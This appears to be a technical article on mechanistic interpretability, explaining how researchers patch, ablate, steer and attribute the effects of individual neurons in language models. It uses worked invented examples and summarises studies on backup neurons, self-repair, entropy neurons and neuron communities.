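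With longer texts, it is harder to change one thing at a time. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for neurons that support language and three kinds of reasoning (formal, physical and social) in six large models. In one physical-reasoning problem, replacing a calm lake with ploughed earth reverses the answer about reflecting sunlight but also changes the vocabulary. The neurons they found might therefore respond to the words rather than to the reasoning. To check this, they repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which can represent the words but cannot solve the problems. GPT-2's neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another as the larger models' neurons did.

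Researchers can also ask a language model to rewrite a text so that only one attribute changes. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* reports that such rewrites introduced a systematic bias. The paper describes rewriting each text twice and using the pair of rewrites to correct for the side effects.

The choice of token position can cause an analysis to miss a neuron entirely. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of each prompt. In "The keys on the table", if a neuron detects the plural at "keys" and passes the information on, its activation there would not be scored. They also kept only problems that the model solved in both versions, so their results may not apply to problems it gets wrong.

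The post also objects more generally that researchers must choose their variables before they can do causal inference, and that no formalism can validate this choice. For example, someone who claims that a component makes a model truthful has to decide what counts as truthful. The post recommends publishing that definition and having people check it against samples of text. The objection applies less to the mediator when it is a single neuron, because a neuron's activation at a given token is a precisely defined number, but it applies fully to words like "gender" or "truthfulness" that describe the cause or the effect. Even for a neuron, setting the activation at one token is a different intervention from setting it at every token, and the two can have different effects.

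### Five values for one neuron

The researcher also has to choose what value to give the neuron. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model chooses between "are" and "is" after a subject that is plural in half of the texts and singular in the other half. The output measure is the logit difference, with positive values favouring "are". The rest of the network contributes +1 to it on plural texts and −1 on singular ones. One neuron has an activation of 6 on plural texts and 2 on singular texts, and later layers respond to it nonlinearly:

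| Neuron's activation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit difference | −5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |

The logit difference is normally 2 on plural texts and −2 on singular ones. Five common replacements give five different pictures of the neuron:

| Replacement | Activation on a plural text | Logit difference on a plural text | Mean squared change over all texts |
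|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 26 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Random other text | 2 or 6 | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Matched text with the other number | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Setting the neuron to zero makes it look indispensable, because the model then strongly prefers the wrong verb. Zeroing an MLP neuron removes its term from the block's sum, so it shows the effect of deleting the neuron, which is useful to someone who wants to shrink the model. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. The neuron in the example is never near zero, and the extreme output this produces has little to do with how the model tells singular from plural. The objection is weaker for a neuron that is near zero on most texts.

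Setting the neuron to its mean keeps its typical contribution but stops it from varying. This shows how much the model relies on changes in the neuron's activation between texts. However, the neuron may never take its mean value. In the example, no text produces an activation of 4.

A value from another text chosen at random is always one the neuron can take, but it is unrelated to the current text, so the result shows how the model behaves when the neuron carries irrelevant and sometimes misleading information. Statisticians use a related idea to avoid the cross-world assumption. The "interventional" effects that Nabi and Benkeser describe are defined by replacing each patient's own mediator value with a random draw from the values patients have under the treatment. The size of such an effect depends on the distribution of those values, and the effect doesn't necessarily describe how the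 treatment works.

Only setting the neuron to its value on the matched text measures mediation for the contrast between plural and singular. Changing the subject reduces the logit difference by 4, and changing the neuron alone reduces it by 2, so the natural indirect effect is half of the total effect. The large squared change is not a defect here, because the intervention is meant to move the output towards the other verb.

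Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal constant to measure how well a model could perform without a component's information. They distinguish between replacements harming performance by deleting information about the text and by "spoofing" later layers with false or contradictory information. Their constant is the one that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model. No other replacement that is independent of the text can do better, because the average result of using a random value is an average over the results of different constants, and so can't be better than the result of the best one. In the example, if the replacement contributes c to the logit difference, the mean squared change is 1 + c², which is smallest when c = 0, at an activation of 5. Real models have no such formula, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark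 for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves the constant by gradient descent.

Li and Janson compared the replacements in GPT-2 Small on a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP block, setting the output to the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as using the value from a random other input. They attribute the additional damage from the other replacements to spoofing. The optimal constant's ranking of components was also the closest to that of matched inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero. The gaps may differ for single neurons, which are much smaller parts of the network. Because the optimal constant involves no second text, it cannot show how much of a contrast between two texts passes through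 a neuron.

The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and replaced their activations during another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% when they did not. They took the replacement values from matched texts, and found similar results when they used means or zeros instead.

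### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Even a value from a matched text can put the network in an unusual state, because every other activation at that layer still comes from the original text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two activations that always lie within a circle of radius r around their average. One text gives (r, 0), measured from that average, and another gives (0, r). Combining the first value from the first text with the second value from the second text gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at √2 times r from the centre. They prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of the individual values can occur. Positivity is therefore still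 a problem in practice, because a researcher can set a neuron to any value, but the network may never produce that value together with the others by itself.

Later layers may ignore the difference, in which case it is harmless for most purposes. It becomes what Grant and colleagues call pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network to demonstrate this, whose output is the sum of three units:

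unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive output means class A. The natural class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), with an output of 0.25, and (0, 1, 1, 0), with an output of 0.5. The natural class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with an output of 0. Unit 3 is inactive in all four states. Grant and colleagues added the average difference between the classes to the first class B state. This switched the state to class A, entirely through unit 3.

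Changing a single coordinate can cause the same kind of problem. If h₂ is set to 1 in the state (1, 0, 1, 0), matching its value in the other class A state, the three units become 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The output is then 2, four times the largest natural output. h₂ appears to have an effect of 1.75, but more than half of that comes from the third unit, which plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

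Measuring how often this happens in real models is difficult because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases in which they did know by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway's threshold was slightly above the highest level that any benchmark prompt reached, so the models behaved as before on those prompts. If an intervention produced the expected answer only while the pathways were switched on, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

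Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones did not identify the bad cases. On a pronoun task, successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful ones, by two common distance measures. Liu and Chen had more success identifying the bad cases when they reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range on natural prompts, and checked how much of the effect remained. This worked well when individual neurons had left their usual range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

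They then applied the check to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject-verb agreement, in which an optimiser searched for an effective direction while avoiding those that carry the genuine signal. All these interventions changed the residual stream rather than an individual neuron. Optimisation is probably the greater danger, because with three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the optimised interventions that succeeded on the pronoun task relied mainly on the pathways. Swapping one neuron's value between two given texts involves no optimisation.

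### What a neuron can do when pushed

Some experiments deliberately push a neuron far beyond its ordinary range. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports the model's answers to "Who are you?" with each of its 442,368 MLP neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, including "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

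The project pushed a neuron by adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. The strongest push was 1.25 times the median length of the residual-stream vector after the neuron's layer. If the reply was incoherent, the project tried factors of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream has length 100, the neuron's output vector has length 1, and its activation normally stays between −3 and 3. The strongest push would equal raising the activation by 125.

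These results show what a neuron's output vector can make the model say, but not what the neuron does when the model answers normally. The push bypasses the neuron's input weights, so a neuron that responded to entirely different texts would give the same result if it had the same output vector. In the notation of the four runs, a push gives Y(0, m), where m need not be the neuron's activation on any text, so it tests influence but not transmission. To test whether the smallpox neuron is a mediator, we would need two ordinary prompts, only one of which leads the model to speak as a virus, and we would check whether swapping the neuron's activation between them changes the reply.

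The project used only one prompt, and another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the replies without human checks. Strong pushes also weaken the assumption that researchers can rerun a text exactly. About a third of replies changed when the project changed only how it grouped the runs into batches, although 536 of 580 clear personas reproduced across three such groupings.

Steering can use smaller changes than this. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by factors between 0 and 2, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. Multiplication is better evidence about the neuron's ordinary role because it has an effect only where the neuron is already active.

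### Estimating effects from gradients

Large searches usually estimate effects from gradients instead of patching every neuron. *Attribution patching* multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output measure:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the activation on the current text, a′ is the replacement, and ∂y/∂a is the slope at a. Running the network on the two texts gives the activations of all neurons. One backward pass, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, gives all the slopes.

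The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′, but it can be wrong otherwise. Suppose the invented verb neuron's contribution rises by 0.25 per unit of activation between 2 and 4, by 0.5 between 4 and 5, and by 1 above 5, which agrees with the earlier figures. On a plural text, the slope at 6 is 1, so the estimated effect of switching the neuron to 2 is −4, while the true effect is −2. Since the total effect is also −4, the neuron would seem to account for all of it. On a singular text, the slope from 2 upwards is 0.25, so the estimated effect of switching to 6 is +1, half of the true +2. If the slope were zero at the starting point, the estimate would be zero however large the true effect. Li and Janson object more generally to using gradients to measure importance, because gradients are local and a model can be highly nonlinear.

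*Integrated gradients* reduces the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. For the verb neuron, the slopes at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the true effect of 2. If only one neuron's activation changes, using enough points always gives the right answer, but this takes several passes per neuron. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for their scores, far too few to change every neuron separately. When many neurons change together, the slope for one depends on the activations of the others, so its score can include interactions that would not occur if a researcher patched it alone.

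*RelP*, the method Arora and colleagues favour, needs only one backward pass. It multiplies the change in activation by the slope in a simplified version of the model. This version has the same output on the current text but holds constant the scaling factor in each normalisation step, the sigmoid factor in SiLU, and the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the others. In gated MLPs, RelP also halves the slope through each of the two factors that the neuron multiplies.

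The halving prevents double counting when an early neuron controls both factors of a product, but it underestimates the neuron's effect when the neuron controls only one. Suppose a later neuron multiplies a gate value of 2 by a second factor of 3 on the current text, and both are 0 on the other text. If an early neuron controls both factors, its true effect on the product is 6. The ordinary gradient gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, and RelP gives 6. If the early neuron controls only the gate, its true effect is still 6, but now the ordinary gradient gives 6 and RelP gives 3. Treating attention weights as constants can cause a more serious error, because a neuron that affects the output only by changing which tokens a later attention head reads from gets a score of zero.

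Arora and colleagues found that RelP selected better sets of neurons than integrated gradients in almost every setting, and they tested the sets by ablating them in the original model. Han and colleagues tested their attribution scores by replacing the activations of more than a thousand neurons at once. Both results support using the scores to find groups of neurons, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a group. To make a claim about one neuron, a researcher can use gradients to find candidates and then patch each one exactly. Patching corrects inflated scores, but it cannot recover a neuron whose score was too low to make it a candidate.

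## Necessity, sufficiency and backup neurons

A researcher who has found a candidate neuron can patch it in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the text on which the model shows the behaviour "clean" and the text on which it doesn't "corrupted". *Noising* means running the clean text with the neuron set to its value from the corrupted text, and the neuron is necessary if the behaviour then fails. *Denoising* means running the corrupted text with the neuron set to its value from the clean text, and the neuron is sufficient if the behaviour returns. With the corrupted text as the original, denoising measures Pearl's natural indirect effect, and noising measures the total indirect effect. In practice, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree, because a patch usually removes or restores only part of the behaviour.

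When both texts are ordinary sentences, whether a patch tests necessity or sufficiency depends on which behaviour is being explained. The hackathon team's patched run replaced neuron 892's "lemon" value with its "apple" value. It therefore tested how far the "apple" value was sufficient for "an" and also how far the "lemon" value was necessary for "a".

A neuron is sufficient only given the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted texts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising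 the neuron alone does, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A neuron near the end of a long computation can therefore be sufficient while performing little of that computation itself.

### Four pairs of neurons

Suppose that the output measure is a logit difference, which is 4 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted one. Two neurons, A and B, could produce this in several ways:

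- **OR:** both neurons are active on the clean text, and the output is 4 if at least one of them is active.
- **AND:** both are active on the clean text, and the output is 4 only if both are.
- **Backup:** A is active on the clean text and adds 4. B becomes active only if the text is clean and A is off, and then adds 3.
- **Cancelling:** both are active on the clean text. A adds 3, B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 4.

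The table shows how much the output falls when we remove neurons from the clean run, and how much it rises when we restore them in the corrupted run. A negative number means the output moved in the opposite direction.

| Pair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
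| Cancelling | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Removing one neuron of the OR pair at a time suggests that neither matters, although removing both eliminates the behaviour. Restoring them one at a time identifies both, but attributes the whole effect to each. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most circuit-finding methods rely on noising, so they cannot fully recover OR pairs. Searching for the smallest set of units that preserves the output doesn't help, because that set needs only one of the two.

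The AND pair gives the opposite result. Each neuron seems to carry the whole effect when we remove it and none when we restore it. The neuron that opens a gate in a gated MLP, which the natural indirect effect missed, is an example.

In the backup pair, A is fully sufficient but looks only a quarter necessary. B scores zero on both tests because it is off in both of the ordinary runs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves by construction that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based on these measurements of the intact model can separate them. Removing A first distinguishes B from an irrelevant unit, because B then contributes 3.

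In both tests, one neuron in the cancelling pair has a large positive effect and the other a large negative effect, although together they contribute nothing. A proposed circuit that left out B, the negative neuron, would output 7, which is more than the whole model produces. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such negative components as an unsolved problem for judging how complete a circuit is.

The result also depends on how B gets its information. In the table, A and B respond to the text separately. If B instead receives A's output as input and subtracts it back out, which researchers call *erasure*, removing A also switches B off. The output stays at 4, so A appears to do nothing.

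A neuron's removal effect equals its restoration effect plus the mediated interaction, the term left over in the formula for direct and indirect effects. This interaction is −4 for each neuron in the OR pair, +4 for each in the AND pair and −3 for A in the backup pair. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much it changes the ranking of attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, rankings by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two texts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.60 for gender bias and about 0.5 for two tasks with less similar texts. For one of these two, in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the text, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. They also prove that the interaction shrinks as the difference in activations between the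 two texts gets smaller, and vanishes if the later layers respond linearly. The direction of patching therefore matters less when the two texts are carefully matched.

### Total and direct effects come apart

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one part of a language model often changes what later parts do. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, so their results provide little evidence about single neurons.

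Their total and direct effects come from ablating a layer rather than changing the text. The total effect is the change in the logit of the model's top answer when all later layers respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when they don't respond, so it includes only the layer's own contribution to that logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also damage later layers that use its output. Outside the late layers, the two effects were poorly correlated.

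The later layers made up for much of the loss. When the team ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers also responded. They normally reduce the logit of the top answer, but they reduced it less when the layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

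Some researchers had suspected that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out for their model, which was trained without dropout. They suggest that training might occasionally break parts of a network by itself, which would favor redundancy, but they call this conjecture.

Erasure and backup have different implications for the ablated part, but they can produce the same direct and total effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of erasure in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 10, the logit is 3. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls to 0. The direct effect is 10 and the total effect is 3, as if the network had repaired 7 points of damage. Now suppose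 the later component is a backup that normally adds nothing but adds 7 when the early one is removed. The logit falls from 10 to 7, so the direct effect is again 10 and the total effect is 3.

With erasure, 3 is an accurate measure of the early component's net contribution, because the intact model got only 3 points from it. With a backup, the early component supplied all 10 points in the intact model, so the ablation result understates its contribution by 7. Comparing direct and total effects cannot distinguish these cases. We have to measure what the later component contributes before the ablation, which is −7 with erasure and 0 with a backup.

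### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. On this view, later components always respond in fixed proportion to the earlier component's output, and ablating that component changes their response according to the same linear relationship rather than triggering a separate repair mechanism. A single ablation can't test this, because one measurement cannot distinguish a proportional response from one that switches on after damage.

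They therefore varied the size of the intervention. Four models from different families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, classified statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact, one true and one false. They measured the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one, over roughly 480 to 600 pairs per model.

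The core identified in each model consists of one or two MLP neurons. In Llama 3 8B, it is a single neuron, 11065 in layer 18. Replacing the core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the whole model's effect on the verdict.

The team described every possible activation v of a core neuron as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 gives the neuron's ordinary activation, 0 gives the midpoint, and −1 gives its activation on the partner statement.

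The dose that a standard ablation delivers depends on the text. The invented verb neuron, for example, has an activation of 6 on plural texts and 2 on singular ones. On a plural text, setting it to its mean of 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which overshoots the singular value. On a singular text, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal even though the researcher meant to remove it.

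At each dose of the core, the team measured the contribution E of a later unit. They gave the unit the activation it had on the partner statement, with the partner's core neurons at the corresponding dose, and recorded how much the verdict suffered. They then fitted a straight line:

E = own + γλ

The team calls a unit a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen contributed −5.7 in the intact model, so it reduced support for the correct verdict. Its contribution rose to +8.7 as the team lowered the dose.

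Of 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, and included both MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. The team fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of a unit's range. The size of γ was partly predictable from the weights alone, as the slope had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how well a unit's input weights matched the core's output vector. Changes in normalisation, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found to be one source of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the response here.

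This is good evidence that many later units respond gradually and that some oppose the answer before any intervention. It is weaker evidence that backups never switch on, because each measurement is an average over hundreds of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still be close to a straight line. The team also chose the 81 units for having output weights that favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion that oppose the answer may not hold elsewhere. They studied only one task, at one token position.

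A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer in the intact model. If own is 2 and γ is −1, the unit contributes 1 at the ordinary dose and 3 at the partner's dose. It helps a little normally and more when the core fails, which is close to what people mean by a backup.

The best-known backups, which may be of this kind, are attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying, and eight others are documented backups. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads reduced the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they kept the backups from responding by holding their outputs at their normal values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven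 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The backups were therefore already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as the team removed more of the main heads. Both findings fit a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same task and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed it, all with negative slopes. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to describe this as recruiting a backup or releasing a counterweight. Under either description, ablating one main head is a poor measure of how much it contributes in the intact network.

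Gong and colleagues also give a way to find backups when the main units are known. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main units, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the team instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method was not just responding to damage. The compute it needs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, which would matter for neurons because there are so many of them, but the team tested it on attention heads.

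### Neurons that act through normalisation

A neuron can also affect the logits by changing the size of the residual stream, independently of the words its output vector favours. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, so a neuron that makes the stream larger shrinks everything else in it.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some last-layer neurons work almost entirely in this way. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons with unusually large output weights that seemed to barely affect the logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights. Stolfo and colleagues found that these *entropy neurons* write to directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are of this kind.

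Ignoring the details of the normalisation, suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3, and the logits of the two leading tokens differ by 5. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to that part. The total length becomes 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), so the normalisation shrinks every logit to three-fifths, and the gap falls from 5 to 3. With only two tokens to choose from, the probability of the leading one falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, so the model is less confident but its answer is the same.

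To test this explanation, the team set each neuron to its mean activation and measured how the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablation while holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. They found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA 2 7B. During repeated text, which models predict with high confidence, entropy neurons hedged against confident errors.

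These neurons appear to do almost nothing if judged by their output vectors. The attribution method RelP would also underestimate their effect, because it treats the scale of each normalisation as a constant. Exact patching detects the effect, but the result depends on the output measure. Ablating an entropy neuron barely changes accuracy, but it changes a logit difference in proportion to that difference's own size. If such a neuron were more active on one text than on the other, it could be mistaken for a mediator of gender, grammar or any other contrast.

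### Testing groups of neurons

If neurons back one another up, it makes sense to test them in groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that recur across texts. For each of 10 million prompts, they used gradients to find the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into thousands of "communities".

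They then ablated neurons on new prompts and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero if they are identical. A community had to pass three tests on a prompt:

- **Necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, apart from a few "always on" neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, changes it little (at most 0.2).
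- **Layer necessity:** setting the community to zero along with those other neurons changes it substantially, so the layers matter in the first place.

This kind of sufficiency is weaker than the kind that denoising measures, where patching must restore the behaviour in a corrupted run. Here the model still reads the clean text, and the attention heads and all other layers work normally, so the test shows only that the other neurons in those layers are dispensable.

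One community has six neurons, spread over six layers between layers 2 and 14, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Neuron 892 does the reverse, choosing the article before the noun. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, caused a median divergence of 0.053. Keeping only the four "always on" neurons caused a divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Some of the other neurons must therefore increase the divergence once the six are gone.

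The team tested all 64 subsets of this community, with the other neurons in the six layers still at zero. These are some of the results:

| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence from the normal prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.65 |
| All except those two and 14182 (layer 12) | 2.20 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| Only 3846 and 14182 | about 0.2 |
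| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the other neurons can compensate. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. It is a graded version of the OR pair. A search that removed one neuron at a time would find nothing.

Another community, with seven neurons, copies names from earlier in the text, such as the name of a file. One of its neurons, number 6134 in layer 23, is critical, and removing it from the group raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Groups that pass the same tests can therefore be organised very differently, and a group can be necessary even if some of its members are not.

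Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. When the team shuffled neurons between communities, keeping the layers and group sizes the same, the shuffled communities still passed on about 3% of prompts. The method therefore does better than chance, but it leaves most predictions unexplained. Some of those predictions may depend on neurons at earlier positions, which the team did not test.

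Arithmetic seems to need much larger groups of neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models solved the same sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each format, the team used gradients to choose candidate neurons, then used exact patching to rank them by their indirect effects. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

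A keep-only test replaced all neurons in the later layers except the shared ones with their means, and a knockout test replaced only the shared ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to bring addition and subtraction close to normal performance. Multiplication and division improved more gradually as more neurons were kept. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, whereas knocking out equally many random neurons had little effect. Attention and the first 16 layers worked normally throughout, so the neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

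The team also took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a probe could read the answer from the residual stream in most cases. Like the "Prize" neuron, some of the patched neurons may only have passed on an answer that earlier neurons had computed. The result shows that the patched neurons can carry an answer between formats, but not where the failed run went wrong.

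### Dividing the credit

A common way to divide credit within a group is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for cooperative games. If all the neurons in a group are ablated and then restored one by one in random order, a neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is restored. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this method to the units of neural networks. The values always add up to the effect of the whole group, and a unit that never changes the output gets zero. No other method satisfies both these conditions and the rest of Shapley's axioms.

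For two neurons there are only two orders. In the OR pair, A adds 4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The other pairs work in the same way, always on the clean text:

| Pair | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 2 |
| Backup | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancelling | 3 | −3 |

These values are fair in that no neuron in an OR pair gets zero and no effect counts twice. But they hide the difference between OR and AND: losing one neuron leaves the effect intact in an OR pair and removes it in an AND pair. They also give the backup neuron 1.5 points for a run in which it was off, because they average over damaged versions of the network as well as the intact one. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that takes over after an ablation. A claim about mediation on a given pair of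 texts should name the one that acts in the intact network, since only its activation carries the difference between the texts. Both parts matter for predicting the effect of deleting a neuron.

Joint ablation can show interactions between neurons that a Shapley value averages out. If removing two neurons together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, they can replace each other. If it does less, as in the AND pair, they may depend on each other. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 subsets of six neurons, but 30 neurons have about a billion subsets. Researchers can get unbiased estimates of Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but no similar shortcut recovers every interaction.

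Testing only pairs would not be enough either. In the "an" community, adding neuron 14182 to the ablation of 11888 and 3846 more than tripled the divergence. Removing more units does not always do more damage, however. For the task with Mary and John, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small reduced the logit difference by 3.7, while ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced it by 4.7.

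One neuron can be considered the main mediator of an effect if removing it eliminates most of the effect, restoring it brings most of the effect back, and both results hold when the other candidates are also removed. The copying neuron, 6134, clearly passes the removal test, but only in a network where most other MLP neurons in the same layers had already been set to zero. Those neurons might include backups, so neuron 6134 could matter less in the intact model. The evidence for neuron 11065 in Llama 3 8B is stronger but supports a more modest claim. Swapping its activation in an otherwise intact model removed 53% of the effect on true-or-false verdicts, a figure that already includes any compensation by later components.

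## From changing the output to carrying a concept

Replacing the activation of neuron 11065 in Llama 3 8B removed 53% of the model's effect on true-or-false verdicts. This indirect effect doesn't justify calling it a truth neuron, because the two texts can differ in more than the concept the researcher has in mind, as with "nurse" and "man". For instance, a true statement may be more familiar from the training data than its false partner, and a neuron that responded to familiarity could have the same indirect effect.

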